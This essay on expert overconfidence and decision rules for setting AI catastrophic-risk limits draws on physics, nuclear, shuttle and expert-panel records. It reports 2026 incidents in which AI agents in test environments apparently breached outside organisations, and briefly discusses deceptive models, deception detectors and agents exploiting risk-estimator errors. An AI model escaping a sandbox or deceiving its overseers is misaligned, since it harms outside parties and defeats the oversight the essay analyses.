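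People's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time, and experts' ranges are also too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv) compared IT professionals with university students on questions about the computer industry and the students' university, and found the two groups about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as the non-experts' ranges.

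Engineers have done no better in their own field. In a 1977 study, seven geotechnical engineers predicted how much more earth would make a test embankment collapse, and none of their 50% ranges contained the answer. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces a graph from the study. Seven independent assessors with accurate ranges would all miss only once in 128 tries, on average. But these seven were answering a single question and were probably misled by the same things.

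### Measurements that later proved wrong

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that the uncertainties physicists reported for fundamental constants had consistently understated the actual errors, even though physicists have better instruments than the people in these experiments and strong professional reasons to state their errors honestly. For example, between 1961 and 1990 the accepted mass of the electron moved by 3.3 times the standard error given in 1961, which should happen about once in a thousand cases.

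*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), the largest study of this kind, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. It compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined standard uncertainty. If scientists had judged their uncertainties correctly and the errors followed a bell curve, about 5% of pairs would differ by more than twice that combined uncertainty.

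| Field | Pairs differing by more than 2 | By more than 5 | Distance that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | Less than 1 in a million | 1.96 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

The last row is the most worrying because those laboratories all measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Researchers in the other fields usually know roughly what they ought to find, which may have made their results agree more closely. Some of the disagreement in medicine reflects real differences in effect, since a drug can work better in one group of patients than in another.

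Some of the errors had unexpected causes. For five years, physicists measuring the mass of a particle at the LEP collider near Geneva didn't realise that current from electric trains was leaking through the collider's vacuum pipe and affecting their results.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used this history to model error. He compared old measurements with much more precise recent ones, which he treated as the true values. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were wrong by more than two of their stated standard deviations. About 5% were wrong by more than four, which is about 700 times as many as a bell curve predicts. These figures are, if anything, too low, because he excluded errors of ten standard deviations or more as probable blunders.

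He found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, at a former uranium plant in Ohio. Lawyers had asked for soil measurements there to be repeated to establish the measurements' credibility in court.

Forecasts did worse. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections made in 1973 with the actual populations in 1985, and US energy projections made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 with the results for 1990. He assumed that a forecaster's low and high figures marked a 68% range, which is generous to the forecaster, and still found that many results fell far outside it. The 1987 energy forecasts were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 ones, as you would expect when forecasting only three years ahead. But the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so they were about as overconfident as before.

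In his model, the true standard deviation is *t* times the stated one, and *t* varies from case to case but is never less than 1. Its values follow the upper half of a bell curve that starts at 1 and has width *u*. When *u* is zero, every stated uncertainty is correct. When *u* is 1 or more, the chance of an error larger than *x* stated standard deviations, for *x* of at least 3, is approximately

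e^(−*x* / (0.7*u* + 0.6)).

A bell curve falls off with the square of *x*, so this tail is much heavier. A *u* of about 1 fits the physical measurements, and a *u* of about 3 fits the projections. The last column of the next table applies the model to an AI risk estimate with a stated standard deviation of half a power of ten. The rule in this example is that the estimate's 95th percentile must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year.

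| Assessors are as accurate as | *u* | Range needed to cover 95% of cases | Highest acceptable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They say they are | 0 | ±1.96 | 1 in 66,000 |
| Physicists | 1 | ±3.8 | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Population and energy forecasters | 3 | ±8.1 | About 1 in 13 million |

AI risk assessors surely resemble the forecasters more than the physicists. To meet a risk limit, a system could therefore need a risk estimate about 200 times lower than the assessors' stated uncertainty would require.

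The mean is even more sensitive. For a median of 1 in 100,000 with the same stated uncertainty, a bell curve gives a mean of about 1 in 52,000, well within the limit. With *u* at 1, the mean has no finite value unless the probability is capped at 1, and with that cap it is about 1 in 2,300. The mean is still the number to compare with the limit, but a mean calculated from overconfident inputs is unreliable.

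### Experts on their own subjects

The mathematician Roger Cooke has spent decades collecting expert estimates on subjects including volcanoes, food poisoning and ice sheets. In each study, a panel gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities a client needs. The panel does the same for calibration variables, which are other quantities from the same field whose true values are known or soon will be, so those estimates can be checked.

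Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reports on 49 such studies with 530 experts. He tested whether each expert's misses could plausibly be due to bad luck. An accurate expert would fail this test about 5% of the time, but 74% of the experts failed. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, plot 6,761 forecasts, nearly the whole set, and show that the true values cluster at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions.

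In one panel whose results are published in full, 20 ice-sheet specialists each answered 16 questions, giving 320 ranges. A count of those results shows that the true value fell outside the 90% range at least 40% of the time, rather than the expected 10%. One expert's ranges missed the true value on at most two questions, while another's missed it on at least 12. Yet when the analysts combined all 20 experts' distributions with equal weights, the result passed the accuracy test.

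Pooling the experts' distributions with equal weights failed the test in only two of the 49 studies. Individual experts usually give ranges that are too narrow, but their ranges cover different values, so the pooled distribution is much wider than any one expert's.

Those panels estimated ordinary quantities, but a panel on AI risk would have to estimate a very small one. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 10,189 forecasts from 40 panels and found that the percentage errors had such heavy tails that their average did not converge. For one very small quantity, the panel's average forecast was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

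### Reactors and shuttles

The best-known attempt to calculate a catastrophic risk from the chances of the individual failures that could cause it is the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study analysed two American reactors and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether this estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated its error bands. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

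That accident alone doesn't refute the estimate. US plants had run for roughly 3,600 reactor-years by 2011. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 16%. The world record is harder to attribute to bad luck, though what it implies depends on how you count.

| What counts | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US light-water power reactors, to 2011 | 1 | 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 |
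| Accidents worldwide, to 2011 | 3 | 14,400 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors destroyed in those accidents | 5 | 14,400 | 1 in 2,900 |
| With four lesser-known partial melts | 9 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Accidents worldwide, to 2026 | 3 | About 20,500 | About 1 in 7,000 |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after one tsunami. The four lesser-known cases happened at Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland and Saint-Laurent in France, which had two. If 1 in 20,000 were right for every reactor worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents by 2011 would have been about 4%.

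Defenders of the study can fairly object that it never covered Chernobyl, a Soviet design with no American equivalent, though critics can reply that Fukushima's reactors were similar in design to one of the two it did cover. Ending the count in 2011, just after an accident, also gives a higher rate than including the accident-free years since. By most of these ways of counting, the estimate was too low by a factor of three to twelve, which is not bad for a first attempt at something so difficult, but is much worse if a regulator had relied on the error bands.

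The managers' risk estimate for the Space Shuttle failed more clearly. They put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, which implies about a one in a million chance of losing two or more in 135 flights, as happened. The working engineers' figure of 1 in 100 implies a 39% chance. Both groups had access to the same hardware and largely the same data, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the managers' mistake.

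Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA used what it had learned since the early flights to recalculate their risk as roughly 1 in 10 per flight. If that is right, even the engineers had been ten times too optimistic. But the shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew, and with a 1 in 10 risk per flight there was only an 8% chance of that happening. The recalculation may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic, perhaps because analysts who know how a system failed can easily imagine other ways it could have failed.

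### When the argument itself is wrong

A range covers errors that the assessor has thought of. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. More careful arithmetic would not have prevented the error, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would take no part in the reaction.

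The flawed-argument formula described earlier requires an estimate of how often expert reasoning is unsound, and scientific retractions are one possible source. Ord and his co-authors cited biomedical data showing about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. The rate has since risen, and by 2022 it was above 2 in 1,000 across the sciences.

These figures can be too low or too high as a guide to errors in risk assessments. Journals retract only a fraction of the papers that contain serious errors, so the true rate of error must be higher. A risk assessment for a new technology is also probably less reliable than an ordinary paper, because nobody can repeat the experiment. But many recent retractions are for fraud by firms that sell fake papers, which has little bearing on an honest risk assessment, and many errors don't change a paper's conclusion.

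A retraction rate can still give a rough minimum for how often published research is seriously wrong. An assessor who claims her argument has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being seriously wrong is claiming to be more reliable than published science, even if only retracted papers are counted as wrong.

### The record in AI

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to a follow-up by the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert in its newer surveys still seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress on benchmarks.

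Good forecasters should occasionally see an outcome they gave a 2.3% chance. Several surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although benchmark scores rise together, so these count as fewer independent misses than they appear to. Forecasts that underestimate an AI model's abilities also do not necessarily underestimate harm by as much. In SaferAI's cyber risk models, greater AI ability raised the expected damage from most kinds of attack, but by a much smaller proportion.

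The containment failures of summer 2026 are more troubling for a safety case. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In a similar incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot from a training run.

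These incidents don't give a failure rate, because neither company has said how many environments it believed were isolated. Three incidents would be a good record among a hundred thousand environments but a very poor one among a few hundred. But an assessor who wrote "the test environment is isolated" probably treated it as a fact, with no range around it, so widening every range in the assessment would leave that assumption unchanged.

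### Evidence that people also err on the side of caution

Experts sometimes overstate risks too. In aerospace, they often estimate component failure rates well above what operators later observe. Nuclear analysts were too optimistic about core melts but overestimated the consequences. A study that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2012 found that the accidents it examined would release much less radioactive material, and more slowly, than analysts had assumed thirty years before.

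Forecasts of AI have also missed in this direction. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring them. Predictions that prove too early are as much a failure of calibration as the Olympiad forecasts, and they suggest that forecasters should widen their ranges in both directions rather than move every estimate towards danger.

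These examples are also subject to selection bias. Suppose engineers correctly estimate the annual risk of disaster at 1,000 facilities as 1 in 10,000 each. Over 50 years, about five of those facilities will have a disaster anyway, and each will look like a case of overconfidence. The other 995 or so will get far less attention. The shuttle and the Reactor Safety Study are famous partly because things went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often risk assessments fail.

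Psychologists dispute the laboratory findings too. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* notes that researchers have questioned how general overconfidence is and have offered several competing explanations for it.

But selection can't explain the results from physics or from Cooke's panels, where the researchers counted hits as well as misses. On that evidence, experts usually give ranges that are too narrow, but whether the true value falls above or below the range varies from case to case.

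### Correcting for it

The simplest correction is to widen every range. If 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time and the errors follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation is about 2.4 times the stated one. AI risk estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so the correction multiplies the exponent of the error factor, and a factor of 10 becomes about 275.

The correction can reverse a verdict. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a system with a median risk of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10 just passes an upper-bound test, and its mean of 1 in 38,000 passes easily. After the correction, its 95th percentile is about 1 in 360 and its mean is about 1 in 500, both far above the limit.

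Applying the same correction to every range is crude. Alpert and Raiffa rejected the idea because the error varied so much between people and between questions, and Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, later found the same variation in about 5,000 of the 90% ranges that Cooke and his colleagues had collected. A uniform correction makes ranges too wide for the quarter of experts whose ranges were already right. Developers who know that a regulator will multiply their uncertainty by 2.4 can divide it by 2.4 before reporting it. Widening a range also leaves it centred on the same estimate, even when that estimate is as far off as the shuttle managers' was.

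*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training modestly improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts, by 6 to 11%. Those forecasters' questions would soon be resolved, so they could also learn from their mistakes.

Pooling experts' whole distributions does more to correct narrow ranges than averaging the ranges does. Suppose one expert's 90% range for an AI system's annual risk is 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, another's is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. Averaging the ends of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale gives 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. This just satisfies an upper-bound test, although neither expert thinks the risk is likely to be in that range. Giving each whole distribution half the weight shows about a 48% chance that the risk is over the limit. Averaging percentiles, as the first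 method does, is common because it is easy, but it failed the accuracy test in 28 of Cooke's 49 studies.

Cooke would go further and give more weight to experts who did well on the calibration variables. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) set the weights using about 80% of each panel's calibration variables and tested them on the rest. The weighted combinations beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on a score that multiplies accuracy by informativeness. When the researchers shuffled answers at random among a panel's members, the experts differed far less than in the real panels, so some experts are better than others at quantifying uncertainty.

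The weighted combinations scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. On statistical accuracy alone, they did slightly worse than equal weights, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. Somebody planning flood defences may value a narrower range, but a regulator of catastrophic risks who fears that the tail is understated has little reason to accept even a small loss of accuracy to get one.

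Researchers also disagree about whether test questions can identify the experts who give reliable ranges. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts differed less from one another than questions did, and concluded that screening by test questions would probably achieve little. Results from the ice-sheet panel support this conclusion when the measure is where the true value fell within each expert's distribution. The question explained 55% of that variation and the expert less than 2%. But Cooke's later work on 40 panels found that the expert mattered more than the question for whether a 90% range contained the true value. Setting a risk limit depends on ranges that contain the true value, so test questions may still be worth asking.

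For AI, the test questions would have to concern things like next year's benchmark scores or the number of ransomware payments. No one knows whether skill at forecasting these carries over to forecasting catastrophes. The follow-up to the 2022 tournament found no clear relation between people's accuracy on questions that had resolved and their estimates of existential risk, so weighting by accuracy would not have helped a regulator decide whom to believe. Equal weights over a balanced panel remain the safer default for estimating total risk, with performance weights for the steps in a risk model where forecasts can be checked against outcomes.

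Independent review is the only one of these corrections that can find a missing route to harm or a false assumption. The Lewis group found, without waiting for an accident, that error bands were too narrow, and a reviewer with access to the network settings might have noticed that a test environment was connected to the internet. But reviewers have to check for themselves, because agreement among experts did not predict accuracy in Cooke's 40 panels. The experts who agreed most with the others about the extremes tended to be accurate in panels that were accurate as a whole, but the worst in inaccurate panels. A second opinion from someone with the same training and data may increase confidence without improving the estimate.

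Review can also discredit an uncertainty range without supplying a replacement. The Lewis group could say that the range was too narrow, but not how wide it should have been or whether the estimate was too high or too low. A regulator who received that verdict on an AI system would no longer have a distribution from which to calculate a mean.

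## Decision rules for when no single probability can be defended

A regulator without a defensible probability distribution may still know which probabilities the evidence has not ruled out. Suppose informed people put a system's annual risk of catastrophe anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and nobody can justify any particular weighting of their estimates. The regulator can then work with the whole set of probabilities, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. The lowest and highest values in the set are called the lower and upper probabilities.

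The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people cannot put a number on every probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on the subject. Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot replace missing information, so an imprecise probability may stay imprecise until new evidence arrives.

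Bets on urns show how a single probability can fail to describe what someone believes. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds an unknown mixture of the two colours. In experiments, people prefer to bet on urn A whether the winning colour is red or black. If they had a single probability for each colour in urn B, this preference would put both below 50%, but the two must add up to 100%. The contradiction disappears if people hold a set of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning.

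### Applying the limit to a set

The range in the running example could come from disagreement about two inputs. Suppose an attack that gets past a system's safeguards has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. Experts disagree about how many attacks capable groups will attempt each year and about the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards. The table shows the annual risk for each combination.

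| Attempts a year | 1 in 10,000 get past | 1 in 1,000 get past | 1 in 100 get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If every combination in a set fell on the same side of the limit, we could tell whether the system complied without knowing which combination was right. Here the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and six combinations are within it while three are above it. This doesn't imply a six-in-nine chance of compliance, because nobody has shown that the nine combinations are equally probable.

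*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. It calls a choice subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. A regulator could apply this by first checking whether one option does at least as well under every probability, and using a more contestable rule only if none does.

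### Judging by the extremes

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, maxmin expected utility, is the best-known rule for a split set. It scores an option *f* by its lowest expected utility over the set *C*:

*V*(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

Under maxmin, the regulator picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range of probabilities is highest. Suppose a year of the system's benefits is worth 1, a catastrophe −10,000, and refusal 0. Operating the system at a risk *p* is then worth 1 − 10,000*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 10,000. At the top of the range, 1 in 100, it is worth −99, so she refuses. With these values, maxmin amounts to requiring the upper probability to be within the limit.

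Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions must behave as if following the maxmin rule. One condition is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, because it hedges. Another is that mixing both options with the same sure outcome never reverses a preference. Someone who accepts all the conditions is committed to maxmin, but the proof doesn't specify which probabilities belong in the set.

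The main complaint about maxmin is that it ignores everything except the worst member. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving a weight *w* to the worst case and the rest to the best. In the running example, the system passes if

*w* × 0.01 + (1 − *w*) × 0.000001 ≤ 0.0001,

which means that *w* can be at most 0.99%. Any weight above about 1% on the worst case fails the system. Hurwicz's rule sounds like a compromise, but over a range this wide it behaves almost exactly like maxmin. If the upper probability were 1 in 5,000, a weight of up to about 50% would pass.

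To approve the system under Hurwicz's rule, a regulator would have to defend a weight of less than 1% on the worst case, which is no easier than defending a probability. Averaging the orders of magnitude would raise the permitted weight to 50%, but it would understate the danger because expected harm rises in proportion to the probability, not its logarithm.

### Weights and penalties

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the regulator use the whole set. She gives each probability *p* a weight *μ*, calculates the expected utility under it, and applies an increasing function *φ* before averaging:

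*V*(*f*) = E*_μ*[*φ*(E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)])].

If *φ* is a straight line, the model ranks options by ordinary expected utility. If it curves so that bad expected results count for more, the decision-maker is averse to not knowing the probability. Klibanoff and colleagues note that the rule approaches maxmin as that aversion grows without limit.

One simple version raises each possible risk to a power *k*, takes the weighted average of the results, and then takes the *k*th root. The earlier risk model with one extreme branch shows the effect. It gives 99.7% weight to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and 0.3% to a risk of 1 in 50.

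| Power *k* | Risk to compare with the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | About 1 in 14,000 | Passes |
| 1.1 | About 1 in 9,200 | Fails |
| 2 | About 1 in 910 | Fails |
| No upper limit (maxmin) | 1 in 50 | Fails |

A very slight aversion is enough to reverse the verdict. The smooth model has two drawbacks for a risk limit. The regulator needs weights for the competing probabilities, and the experts can't agree on those weights. The verdict also depends on which uncertainties analysts classify as chance and which as ignorance, because *φ* penalises only ignorance. With *k* at 2, an assessor who treats a 10% chance of a hidden flaw as ignorance gets a risk of about 1 in 320, while one who treats it as chance gets 1 in 1,000.

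*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) provides a foundation for the smooth model in a special case where the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That assumption suits repeated events such as phishing attacks much better than AI catastrophes.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent worry about a different kind of error. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, distinguish uncertainty about how to weight several models from the fear that the models themselves are wrong. To deal with the second problem, the regulator can start with a reference probability *q* and let an imaginary opponent replace it with a worse one, *p*. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from *q*:

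*V*(*f*) = min over *p* of {E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *θ* × *D*(*p*, *q*)}.

*D* is relative entropy, a measure of how far *p* departs from *q*. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* uses a penalty of this kind to consider only alternatives statistically close to each model. A smaller *θ* lowers the penalty on departures and makes the rule more cautious.

For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, with a loss *L*, the opponent maximises *pL* − *θD*(*p*, *q*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

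*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(*L*/*θ*) × *q* / (1 − *q*).

For a given loss, the penalty therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a fixed number, much like an uncertainty factor. A reference risk of 1 in 100,000 passes if that number is below 10. The number grows with the size of the loss. If it is 10 for one loss, it is 100 for a loss twice as large.

Nobody has measured *θ* for AI. Like any multiplier, the penalty also does little to account for routes to harm that the reference model leaves out.

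### How wrong the estimate can be

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory asks how far an estimate could be from the truth before the system breached the limit. If *U*(*h*) contains every risk within *h* powers of ten of the estimate, then

robustness = the largest *h* for which every risk in *U*(*h*) is within the limit.

An estimate of 1 in 100,000 has a robustness of one power of ten. This approach is a form of robust satisficing, or looking for an option that is good enough under the widest possible range of errors.

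A rule that chooses the system able to withstand more uncertainty before its worst-case risk reaches the limit can favour the system with the higher estimated risk. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000. System A has an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000,000 but relies on new safeguards, so each step of uncertainty raises its worst-case risk by 1.5 powers of ten. System B has an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 but strict access controls, so each step raises its worst-case risk by only half a power of ten. System A reaches the limit after about 1.3 steps and system B after 2, so the rule favours system B.

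Info-gap theory needs no probabilities, but the regulator still has to decide how much robustness is enough. The theory also measures error from the best estimate, which is a poor starting point if that estimate is little better than a guess. The median estimate from the five assessors in the first section was 1 in 50,000. The true risk could be up to 5 times the median without breaching the limit, but the highest assessor's estimate was 500 times the median.

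In robust decision making, which the policy researcher Robert Lempert helped develop, analysts test a plan against many combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the plan. In the table of attempts and safeguards, the system fails whenever more than one attack per century is expected to get past the safeguards. If the developer could guarantee that no more than 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the system would comply whether there were 1, 10 or 100 attempts a year. It would also comply if the developer vetted customers so thoroughly that only one capable attempt a year remained.

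This is the most useful method for a developer because it shows how to bring every estimate in the set within the limit without first settling which is right. It also shows what to test. By the earlier calculation, showing with 95% confidence that no more than 1 attempt in 10,000 gets through would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. But analysts can only try assumptions they have thought of.

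The decision theorists Brian Hill and Richard Bradley have developed approaches in which experts state several nested probability ranges, with more confidence in the wider ones. The more serious the decision, the more confidence the regulator requires and the wider the range she must use. In the hypothetical figures below, she compares the top of each range with the limit.

| Decision | Confidence required | Range of annual risk | Verdict |
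|---|---|---|---|
| One-month trial that can be stopped | Moderate | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20,000 | Passes |
| One year of public access | High | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5,000 | Fails |
| Release for anyone to download | Very high | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | Fails |

This rule fits the earlier case for permitting systems in stages. A regulator can act on a narrow range of probabilities when she can reverse the decision, and use the full range when she can't. But the rule requires someone to grade the stakes, and a developer will want a low grade. For the most serious decisions, it reverts to maxmin over every probability that anyone considers possible.

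### Who gets into the set

Maxmin uses the worst estimate in the set, so one person can determine whether a system passes by persuading the regulator to include or exclude a single high estimate. If there is no limit on which estimates can be added, every system will eventually fail, because someone can always imagine a worse case. The rule therefore needs a criterion for which estimates to include.

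In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a decision rule for blocking an AI agent's dangerous actions. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Using the committee's highest risk estimate avoids underestimating the risk, because that estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much power as a credible one.

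Bengio and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to calculate how credible each theory is after the data so far. They rank the theories from most to least credible and keep a theory if it has at least a share *α* of the combined credibility of itself and all those ranked above it. The highest risk among the theories they keep is an upper bound on the true risk, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if

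*α* < *δ* × (the correct theory's credibility before any data).

Suppose the data leave three theories of an AI system.

| Theory | Credibility | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards work | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| The safeguards partly work | 9.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| There is a hidden flaw | 0.3% | 1 in 50 |

If the regulator wants 95% confidence, *δ* is 5%. If she also thinks the correct theory started with at least 10% credibility, *α* can be just under 0.5%. This excludes the hidden-flaw theory from the set, and the system passes with a bound of 1 in 20,000. If the correct theory might have started with only 1%, *α* must be below 0.05%, which keeps the hidden-flaw theory in the set, and the system fails. She has to choose the minimum starting credibility without knowing which theory is correct, and the bound doesn't hold if the correct theory isn't on the list at all.

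A guarantee that fails 5% of the time cannot by itself support a limit of 1 in 10,000, by the worst-case reasoning in the section on confidence. Lowering *δ* to 1 in 10,000 with the same 1% minimum would bring *α* below one in a million, and the set would then include almost any theory.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions and learned from the rewards. Rewards above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high. It blocked almost everything when *α* was near zero, so there were few explosions but little reward, and it blocked few actions when *α* was near 1, so explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes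 worse.

That result gives some support to using the mean as a default where credible weights exist, although a ten-action game is weak evidence about catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues also note that the credibilities are hard to calculate, that some theories may continue to classify harmless actions as dangerous however much data is collected, and that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimator. The bound covers one action at a time, so a regulator would have to divide an annual limit among all the agent's potentially dangerous actions.

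Another way to choose which models to consider is by how close they are to the one in use. In *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, Assa (2026) asks whether a finding that a risk exceeds a threshold would survive reasonable changes to the data, the type of model or its parameters. His examples concern finance and floods. In one, a bank has a capital threshold of 100. Its current model gives a tail loss of 112, which is a breach, but an alternative model gives 96, so the breach is not robust enough for the bank to certify.

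Assa distinguishes certifying a claim from acting on it. A banking supervisor can require precautions because a crisis occurs in every relevant stress scenario, without claiming that a crisis is under way. An AI regulator who cannot certify that a risk limit has been breached could require precautions on the same basis, as the German climate ruling also suggests.

The test also applies to findings of compliance. A system with a median risk of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 30 has a mean risk of about 1 in 12,000 and passes. Raising the error factor to 40 brings the mean to about 1 in 8,000, and the system fails. Since few assessors could tell an error factor of 30 from one of 40, the regulator shouldn't rely on that pass. But the regulator still has to decide which changes count as reasonable, and a developer could get a robust verdict by comparing its model only with nearly identical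 ones.

### When evidence widens the range

Evidence sometimes widens a range of probabilities, though people expect it to narrow the range. This is called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents a puzzle about it by the philosopher Roger White. Someone writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the coin's own markings and toss it, and it lands with the statement face up.

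Before seeing this, you gave heads a probability of exactly 50%. You now know that the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Since you have no idea whether the statement is true, your probability of heads now runs from 0 to 100%. It would have the same range if the denial had landed face up.

An AI test of unknown quality can have this effect. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 1% chance of being deceptive, that a deceptive model poses an annual risk of 1 in 200, and that an honest one poses almost none. The developer runs a new deception detector on the model. Experts say its accuracy is somewhere between 20% and 90%, whether the model is deceptive or honest.

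| Detector's result | Probability of deception | Highest annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Deceptive | 0.25% to 8.3% | 1 in 2,400 |
| Honest | 0.11% to 3.9% | About 1 in 5,200 |

The system complies before the test but fails under maxmin after it, whatever the result. A developer who understood this would not run the test. A regulator who knew in advance that she would reject the system after any result might wonder why she had not already rejected it.

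One reply is that the range leaves out part of what she believes. Each expert in the set updates sensibly and expects their estimate, on average, to stay the same. The range widens because the experts disagree about what the result means. This explains dilation but doesn't remove the developer's incentive to avoid testing.

A better remedy is to measure the detector's accuracy before using it. If the experts agreed it was right at least 60% of the time, a result of "honest" would lower everyone's estimate, and the highest annual risk would fall to about 1 in 30,000. A regulator could therefore refuse to count a test until its developer had shown it was better than chance.

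Complete ignorance causes the opposite problem, because evidence then has no effect on the range. If the set includes someone who is certain that the system has a flaw, no finding that the flaw could possibly produce will change that person's mind, so the upper probability of a flaw stays at 100%. If the upper probability starts at 99% instead, a finding 100 times as likely without the flaw as with it lowers it to about 50%, and a second independent finding of the same strength lowers it to about 1%. A set used for regulation should therefore exclude certainty in either direction.

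### Whether the rules contradict themselves

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that imprecise probabilities lead people to turn down guaranteed gains. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, you are offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin that could be biased to any degree. With bet A, you lose 10 on heads and win 15 on tails. Bet B reverses these payoffs, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so someone who applies maxmin to each separately refuses both.

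A regulator could make the same mistake with two AI tools that affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Suppose that under each of two theories, a different tool raises the risk and the other lowers it by more. Approving both tools would lower the risk whichever theory is true, but each would fail if judged separately because it raises the risk under one theory.

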